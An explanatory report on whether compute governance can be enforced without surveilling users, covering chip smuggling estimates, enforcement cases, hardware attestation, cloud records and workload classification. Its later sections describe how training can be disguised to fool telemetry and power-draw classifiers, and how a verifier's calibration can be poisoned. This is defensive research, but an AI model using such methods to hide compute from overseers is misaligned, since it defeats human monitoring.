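# Whether compute governance can be enforced without intrusive surveillance of users

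## Why are compute controls said to be either unenforceable or invasive?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, needed to build and run it. Its rules apply to chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, and to the data centres that house them. Developers use these chips for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, the computation that produces each of the model's answers. Engineers usually measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it took.

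Compute attracts regulators because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which a developer cannot easily hide. A seller or a state can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform. Regulation is also easier because very few companies, and at some steps only one, can design or make the most advanced chips. Sources disagree about how excludable compute is. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, from AI Frontiers, treats compute as only the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium.

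Governments have used or considered four main kinds of rule. Export controls ban or require licenses for the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, as the United States has done with China since October 2022. Training-compute thresholds impose extra duties on developers of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. Reporting rules require companies to tell a government about large training runs, as a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. International agreements would cap or halt AI development in several countries at once. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes such limits in detail. In its "Plan A", the US and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

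### The objection

Critics say that rules of this sort must fail in one of two ways. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and states with something to gain will evade a rule that exists only on paper.
2. An enforcer can stop the evasion only by knowing what chips are doing after their sale.
3. Knowing what chips are doing means watching the people who use them.
4. Compute rules are therefore either empty or intrusive.

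There is good evidence that chip export controls can be evaded. In late 2024, neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably find out who held a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and officials can take years to expose it and add it to the list.

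The other two premises rest on the many uses of AI chips. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by the pseudonymous writer thedavidsj, contrasts the chips with uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the fuel and ignore electricity users. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and harmful computations run on the same hardware as harmless ones. The writer, who claims to have helped advise the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to identify only the excessively risky computations and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably is none. The essay calls the proposed controls something "we would all recognize as draconian in any other context".

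Others make the argument against particular policies. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose makes it against a worldwide pause. She doubts that states could set up a pause that works, and thinks that if they did, the means of enforcing it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so any attempt to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would erode, and governments that persisted would need increasingly demanding measures. They worry more about state control over what companies and researchers may publish than about officials reading people's prompts.

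Supporters of compute governance accept part of this criticism. Heim and colleagues warn that such governance can infringe civil liberties, entrench authoritarian regimes and leak private data, and they write that "some things are better ungoverned".

The objection also grows stronger as researchers find ways to reach a given capability with less computation. A threshold that today catches only a few large companies would have to fall to keep catching the same capability. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin worried that a home computer might one day train what now needs a supercomputer. Tracking every dangerous collection of chips would then be "both impractical and invasive", according to the episode's summary. Some models already fall below any plausible threshold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, for example, predicted the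 shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy after less than 10²³ operations of training. Heim and colleagues answer that the most capable models will probably stay with a few developers for as long as greater scale keeps bringing enough benefit. That answer supports a rule about the few largest developers, but not one meant to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands permanently.

Most of the critics have this more demanding kind of rule in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention, and thedavidsj accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* is also hostile to much AI regulation, but it concedes that hardware restrictions are by far the most feasible to impose without overriding individual rights. Its charge of "total surveillance" concerns restrictions on software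 and publication, which would mean controlling engineers and researchers.

### Which users?

Much of the disagreement over surveillance arises because "user" can mean three different parties. The chip operator owns or runs the chips, as Amazon does in its data centres. The cloud customer rents computing power from the operator. The end user types questions into an AI service.

A measure can expose only one of these parties. A register of everyone who owns more than 5,000 AI chips, which Heim suggested in the podcast, exposes chip operators. An identity check on companies that rent very large amounts of AI computing exposes those cloud customers, and Heim and colleagues expect it to impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. A requirement to store prompts and hand them over exposes end users. Operators often know little about their customers' work. Netflix can run on Amazon's servers, even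 though the two companies compete in video streaming, because Amazon sees only "how many chips for how many hours", as Heim put it.

In July 2026, critics and defenders of Plan A's chip rules had different users in mind. Critics had called the rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip factories, chip buyers such as Google, and data centres would have to register with the government and submit to inspection. Data centres that train models would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Alexander compared the burden to the rules for factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax, which are a nuisance to those businesses but have not produced a police state.

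This is a persuasive account of what chip operators would face, but a critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, is about end users. Under Plan A, governments would monitor inference in plain text through optical taps in data centres. The critique says this would make it "technically trivial for government to surveil basically anything that runs through AI inference". The plan includes zero data retention, a promise that AI companies will not store consumers' prompts. By the critic's account, the full promise would cover computing equal to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide, and a probabilistic version would cover up to 100 million. Computing equal to up to 100 billion H100s would run with no such promise. The critic also finds no mechanism that would hold a government to the promise.

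One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the outlook on surveillance is worse under nearly every alternative, and that the plan would still work with a much larger share of inference under zero retention. If that is right, enforcement does not depend on storing most people's prompts. However, the taps would remain, and a later government could start storing the data that passes through them.

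### The hardware reply

Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms argue that regulators can learn what chips are doing without watching people. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports on, verifies or limits the chip's use. IFP, a US think tank, published one of the strongest versions of this argument in 2025. It argues that policymakers have to choose between forgoing oversight and sacrificing privacy only because today's AI hardware and software cannot produce trustworthy evidence without exposing everything else. With better hardware, a verifier (a regulator, an auditor or another state) could confirm a single fact, such as that a training run stayed below a threshold, without seeing the code, the data or any conversation. IFP compares this to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had been driven without revealing anything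 about individual trips.

A chip might also enforce a limit without reporting anything. CNAS describes an offline licence that the chip uses up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Supporters argue that here, too, an enforcer can stop evasion without knowing what chips are doing, since whoever issues the licence need not find out what the chip did with it.

Both ideas build on technology that smartphones already use. When an iPhone starts, its processor first runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. This program is the phone's hardware root of trust, which all later checks depend on and software updates can't change. It checks that the next piece of software carries Apple's digital signature, that piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Some of the early pieces are firmware, the software that controls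 a device's hardware directly. If a signature is missing or wrong, the phone doesn't load that software. These checks don't require Apple to see the owner's messages or photographs.

Attestation lets someone far away check what software a device has loaded. The device computes a digital fingerprint of that software, signs the fingerprint with a secret key held in its hardware, and sends the result. A verifier who can check the signature then knows that a genuine device has loaded exactly that software. Google uses a method of this kind to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

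A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. iPhones keep fingerprint and face data in a similar protected area. Confidential computing means running a workload inside a TEE, with attestation to prove it, and Nvidia's H100 already supports this.

The check that keeps tampered software off an iPhone also stops owners from installing programs that Apple has not approved. A buyer who objects can choose a different phone, but a legal mandate covering every advanced AI chip would leave buyers with no alternative. Putting a function in hardware also doesn't make it private. CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency promoted it as a security device, but it contained a back door through which officials could access private data.

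### From a demonstration to treaty proposals

In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and Mithril Security, a start-up, released a demonstration of hardware-backed tools. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) offered such tools as an answer to the worry that compute governance is "unenforceable or enforceable only with intrusive surveillance".

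Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a scenario in which a "custodian" leases a valuable model to a "borrower", who runs it on the borrower's own premises. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It therefore ships a server that contains an Intel processor with a TEE but no model. The server sends the custodian an attestation. Once the custodian has confirmed that the right code is running in isolated memory, it sends the model in encrypted form, and only the TEE holds the key. Before answering each end user's query, the TEE checks with the custodian's server that the user has some of a fixed quota left. If the custodian shuts its server down, the TEE stops answering queries.

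So the custodian could enforce a quota and an off-switch on a machine in someone else's building using only a count of requests. This still falls short of answering the objection. The model was COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging system, and it ran on an ordinary Intel processor rather than an AI chip. The Future of Life Institute said that the system's speed and certain hardware attacks were obstacles to real use. The count also recorded how much each end user used the model, though not what they asked. And the controls covered only one model on one server, so a borrower with other machines could run anything else on them. Export controls and treaties also have to deal with people who never agreed to a lease.

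Later proposals move the controls from the model to the chip. In December 2024 CNAS proposed the offline licence, a check that estimates a chip's rough location from how long it takes to answer a signal, and a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Members of the US Congress took up the location check the following year in the Chip Security Act. IFP went further and proposed a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip to verify many different claims about the chip's work. If anyone tampered with the enclosure around both, it would wipe their secrets and disable the chip. The think tank asked for about $30 million over three years to develop a prototype. Plan A makes such hardware part of a treaty. Its chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the US or China halt them at any time, and would use cruder kill switches until that technology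 is ready.

The hardware lags behind these plans. CNAS notes that designers of commercial mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, the kind a government enforcing export controls or a treaty would face. Plan A seeks declarations and retrofits for about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, but Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist. He also disputes supporters' description of the plan's verification as "trustless", because each state would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. The declaration matters most for enforcement, because attestation can show what software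 a known chip has loaded but cannot reveal a chip that its owner never declared.

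## How much do compute controls leak today?

US export controls on AI chips are the best test of whether a government can enforce compute rules. Chinese buyers want the chips badly, and there are now court records, trade data and several estimates of how many got through. Rules about training runs are newer, and there is much less evidence on how often developers break them.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

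The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

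Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. On the export side, it added up the cases that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. It lowered that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

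The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Allegations about two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of cases.

Two earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 online listings in China that together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI also took its range for dealers' sales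 from CNAS.

Customs records provide a more independent check on these estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap this large is consistent with smuggling on the estimated scale, though two countries' trade figures can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

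The highest recent figure is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that to 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 2.1 million H200s. Either would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure covers a period ending almost a year later. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count or explained how it converts chips into power, so its figure deserves less weight.

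Nvidia puts diversion much lower, at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That figure excludes any diversion that prosecutors have not brought to court. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* recounts. But in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

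### How the main cases came to light

US prosecutors have brought only about six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. The first conviction came in October 2025, when Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, as the local news site Covering Katy reported, and the authorities arrested Hsu that May. The US attorney said investigators had kept about $100 million of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered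 chips to China* (2025).

The Super Micro case is far larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, and two other men with conspiring to divert its servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction. At least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

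The public record does not show what first raised suspicion. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had already deceived Super Micro's auditors in August 2025 and later tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspector. One defendant, the contractor Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the third man was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant.

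US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. By November 2026 the investigation had lasted two years. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang previously maintained that there was no evidence against Megaspeed, but has since said he wants to "get to the bottom of this", according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to ‘get to the bottom’*.

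In the two larger cases, the authorities mostly reconstructed what had already happened. Epoch AI likewise distinguishes detecting smuggling from intercepting it, since catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. Detecting those shipments helps prosecutors, but the chips are already in China by then.

### What does the enforcer have to work with?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the export controls. Its enforcement unit had a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Peters (2026), who runs it. The 2026 budget is $122 million, with 299 positions and 25 enforcement officials abroad. The servers in the Super Micro case alone cost about twenty times the 2026 budget, and the unit also polices exports of many other goods with both civilian and military uses. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27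 BIS Budget* that the unit was "spread too thin" and ought to be orders of magnitude larger. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

The Bureau's main tool after a sale is the end-use check, in which an officer confirms that goods are being used as the export rules and any licence require. Officers made just over 1,400 of these checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the findings Kamlager-Dove (2026) drafted in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*. According to the same findings, there were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned to them. Kessler's figure of 25 may include other staff or later hires.

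A visit also shows only what was in a building that day. Sellers are supposed to fill some of the gap, and Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify their use and accept inspections. But GZERO Media reports that these inspections are often the responsibility of local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell.

Penalties are another weak point. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher, which Peters considers too low to deter smugglers. BIS has become stricter, with penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia interfered in the Megaspeed case, but BIS says that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

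For a long time, officials could not rely on Nvidia to tell them where its chips were. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) operating outside the United States to run its tracking software. Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking through the Chip Security Act.

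### Leaks that need no smuggler

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. Until November 2026, the controls restricted where a chip went but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to a data centre in Malaysia. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Epoch AI's smuggling estimates don't include this computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use rented chips unless cloud providers check who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for many such arrangements.

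The US government has also approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced American chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, The Korea Times reports. These chips may not all be delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 to China. Still, the approvals exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of total smuggling by the end of 2025. They limit what enforcement can achieve, but they don't show that the controls are unenforceable.

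One weakness of rules on training runs is that each cloud provider's records of chip use cover only its own customers. A customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several, or across countries, as Ansari notes in the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The survey also reports that software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Accuracy falls when the training is spread over several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

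Training-compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves. According to Ansari, none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has declared every run. A developer could also stay under a threshold while reporting every run accurately, for example by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). The compute used to train the existing model might not count towards the new model's total.

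### Which leaks could hardware close?

Hardware could address two of these leaks fairly directly. If chips could prove roughly where they were, diversion would show up sooner and without a site visit. If they kept a reliable count of their operations, developers would find it harder to under-report training runs. A shared system for adding up these counts would also help with work split among cloud providers, if each provider linked the chips to the right customer. Location checks would not catch renting abroad, because the chip is where it is supposed to be. Stopping that depends on identifying the cloud customer.

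Four other limits would remain even if the new hardware worked perfectly.

A mechanism that needs new silicon would miss every AI chip already sold, although some of those chips could gain new functions through a firmware update. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Existing chips' share of the total shrinks quickly, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grew at that rate and every new chip carried a mechanism from tomorrow, the old chips would hold about 40 percent of the world's AI compute after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

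Delaying on-chip mechanisms, however, would increase the stock of chips that lack them. Ansari cites an estimate that the mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. At the same growth rate, the stock without them would be about four times larger after 18 months and nearly forty times larger after four years.

Old chips also remain useful for training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 3,200 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute would be enough for about 200 such runs at once.

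An American mandate would not reach chips that Huawei designs and sells in China, though there are few of them for now. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million from the United States. Even 62,000 B300s could train many models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a fixed threshold at that level already cannot keep China from training such models. Huawei's output is a much smaller threat to a rule meant to keep China from matching the largest American projects.

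**Training spread over many sites.** The 2023 US executive order also required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. A developer who trained one model across ten sites with 10,000 chips each could have kept every site below the reporting threshold. Slower links between sites make such training harder, but methods that need less communication reduce that difficulty. The cap on high-speed connections that CNAS has proposed would therefore become less effective as those methods improved. Even if each chip counted its operations correctly, the counts would not show that ten sites were training the same model.

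Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result. The rate varies by task and is hard to measure, but even a moderate rate soon weakens a compute threshold. If the requirement halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take an eighth of that in three years, and about 400 H100s could train it in three months. If it halves every eight months, the requirement would fall more than twentyfold over the same three years, and about 140 H100s would be enough. Accurate metering wouldn't help, because the developer would be below the threshold.

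According to Ansari, the compute used to train leading models doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers every year, which is one reason some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator has to keep raising the threshold to supervise only the largest developers, but keep lowering it to control a fixed capability.

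### How far is "unenforceable" true?

There is strong evidence that compute controls cannot stop a determined state from reaching a fixed level of capability. China has enough smuggled chips, approved imports, rented computing power and domestic chips to train models well above today's legal thresholds. Location checks and accurate metering of compute use would restrict some of these routes, but they would not stop China from training such models.

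Leaky controls can still make the largest projects slower and more expensive, and export controls need to do little more than that to be useful. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers risk losing shipments. Epoch AI's figures also imply that all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was less than a tenth of the world's. Not all of that gap is due to American enforcement, since China has restricted some imports itself, and the figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 660,000 H100-equivalents were shared among many buyers and were only about as much as one American company, xAI, had at the time. A treaty that had to rule out even one secret training run would need far tighter enforcement.

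## What does an enforcer need to know, and how much of it concerns users?

Tighter enforcement requires more information about chips, but much of it has little to do with users. A smuggling investigator needs to know where a chip is and who has it. An official enforcing a training threshold needs to know how much computation a developer used. Neither needs to read anyone's prompts. The objection's third premise, that knowing what chips are doing means watching the people who use them, is therefore true of only some rules.

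The table below ranks six kinds of information from least to most revealing. The last column draws mainly on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), in which Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues used interviews and privacy policies to find out what cloud providers record.

| Information | Rules that need it | Whose privacy it touches | Do cloud providers already hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's location | Export controls, treaty declarations | Chip operator | Yes, for their own chips |
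| Who owns or rents it | Export controls, chip registers, identity checks | Chip operator, cloud customer | Yes, though customers can give false details |
| Chip-hours used | Training-compute thresholds | Cloud customer | Yes, for billing |
| Type of workload | Limits on training that leave inference free | Cloud customer | Partly, for maintenance |
| Properties of a model, such as its training data or test results | Special duties for biological models, compulsory safety tests | Cloud customer, people described in the training data | No |
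| Code, data and prompts | Bans on particular uses | Cloud customer, end user | Not normally in readable form |

The order is approximate because the other information reveals more when it is attached to a name. Rivals who see a company's name next to its chip-hour total can estimate how large its next model might be, but they would learn little from the total alone.

### How much can a count of chips and hours show?

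Cloud providers charge by the chip and the hour, so an invoice is enough to work out the largest training run that a customer could have carried out. Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 H100s. Each chip performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The time they would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, is:

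10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 10.1 million seconds ≈ 117 days

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would need about 290 days.

A customer who rented these chips for only 30 days cannot have reached the threshold with them, and an official can work this out without seeing any code or data. To be safe, the calculation should assume the fastest number format, since H100s run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. That would shorten the 117 days to about 59, which is still longer than the rental.

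Very few customers rent on this scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a developer would need about 60,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. If each chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough. With either figure, a regulator could ignore almost all of a cloud provider's customers. End users would not be counted, because an AI company is a single customer no matter how many people use its service.

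Providers can also estimate computation from measurements, such as a chip's internal count of the instructions it has carried out. These measurements give a tighter upper limit than an invoice because they exclude idle time. They still overstate the size of a run if some of the operations were not part of it.

The count misses companies that own their chips, because no cloud provider invoices them. A regulator would have to rely on those companies' own records or inspect their data centres. Customers can also split a run among providers, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as the customer's total compute. A rule could then cover, for example, anyone who rents enough chips to reach the threshold within a year, even if they leave the provider after two months.

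A more serious limit is that the count does not show what the chips did. In 290 days, the 10,000 H100s could train one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, train ten models with 10²⁵ each, or spend the whole time answering prompts. The invoice would be the same in each case, but only the single large run would reach the threshold. An official can ask the customer which it was, but needs some way to check the answer.

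### Identity checks on cloud customers

Proposals for "know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out, would require cloud providers to verify who rents large amounts of computing power, since an invoice is of little use to a regulator if the name on it is false.

Providers already collect much of what they would need. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, their records can include names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses customers log in from. They can also include cookies that describe which websites a customer has visited, though enforcing a compute rule doesn't obviously require this information.

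Determined evaders can get past a simple check with stolen documents, shell companies or accounts that someone else has already verified. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests borrowing from the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can involve commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its ultimate owners. Such a check is intrusive for the owners, but it would affect few people if only the largest customers were checked.

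How much privacy users lose therefore depends on which customers the rule covers. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold. Providers would not look at code or data, and someone renting a few chips for a research project would never come close to the threshold. By contrast, the identification rules that the US Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in 2024 were not limited to advanced AI, so they would have covered many people who posed no AI risk.

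Providers could share their records to stop a customer rejected by one provider from going to another. But a shared database would hold far more information about companies and their owners than any single provider does now.

### Can a verifier tell training from inference?

Some proposed treaties would restrict large training runs but not inference. Their verifiers would need to work out from outward signs what type of task a chip is performing, which is called workload classification.

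Training and inference leave different signs because they involve different steps. To answer a prompt, a model only has to run forwards, from input to output. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights contributed to its errors, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as processing it. Large training runs also tend to keep thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little of the internet traffic that a service needs to answer its users' prompts.

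The 95 percent accuracy Ansari reports is an early result from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records of more than 3,000 workloads. The software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs. Researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* also warns that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

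Newer tests cover attempts to hide training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the work that was not training.

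They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. The disguises included slowing the chip down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while that copy gave a low probability that training was under way. This and similar tricks evaded the existing classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every trick it had been retrained on, but only 43 to 87 percent of training disguised by comparable new tricks. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguises that spread training over several chips. That is encouraging for rules about large runs, although the biggest machines tested had eight chips.

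These results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can usually trust them, because its customer controls only the software it brings. A chip operator trying to deceive a regulator controls the whole machine, so it could send false readings or replay old ones from a permitted workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, points out that a verifier could be more confident that readings came from the right chip if the hardware signed them.

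An enforcer could also measure the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the brief, deep dip in power that the update step caused.

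The hardest disguise to detect mixed a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts only a small number of added weights. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time when it had not been trained on this disguise. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. Disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

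In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a system to recognize an operator's declared work and raise an alarm at anything else, rather than look for training specifically. It used a similar probe on one H200. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

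An operator could defeat this system by running undeclared training while the verifier recorded the declared work. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity. The system then missed his best-disguised training run completely. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so checking for either would not have exposed the problem. A verifier would have to supervise the recordings and test the system with well-hidden training.

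### Errors and private information in the readings

In April 2026 Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. A few figures now exist, but they come from small experiments. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at the rate Kimpson found, a verifier would receive more than 1,000 an hour. Combining the readings from many chips might reduce that number, but Kimpson tested only one chip at a time, running a model far smaller than today's leading systems.

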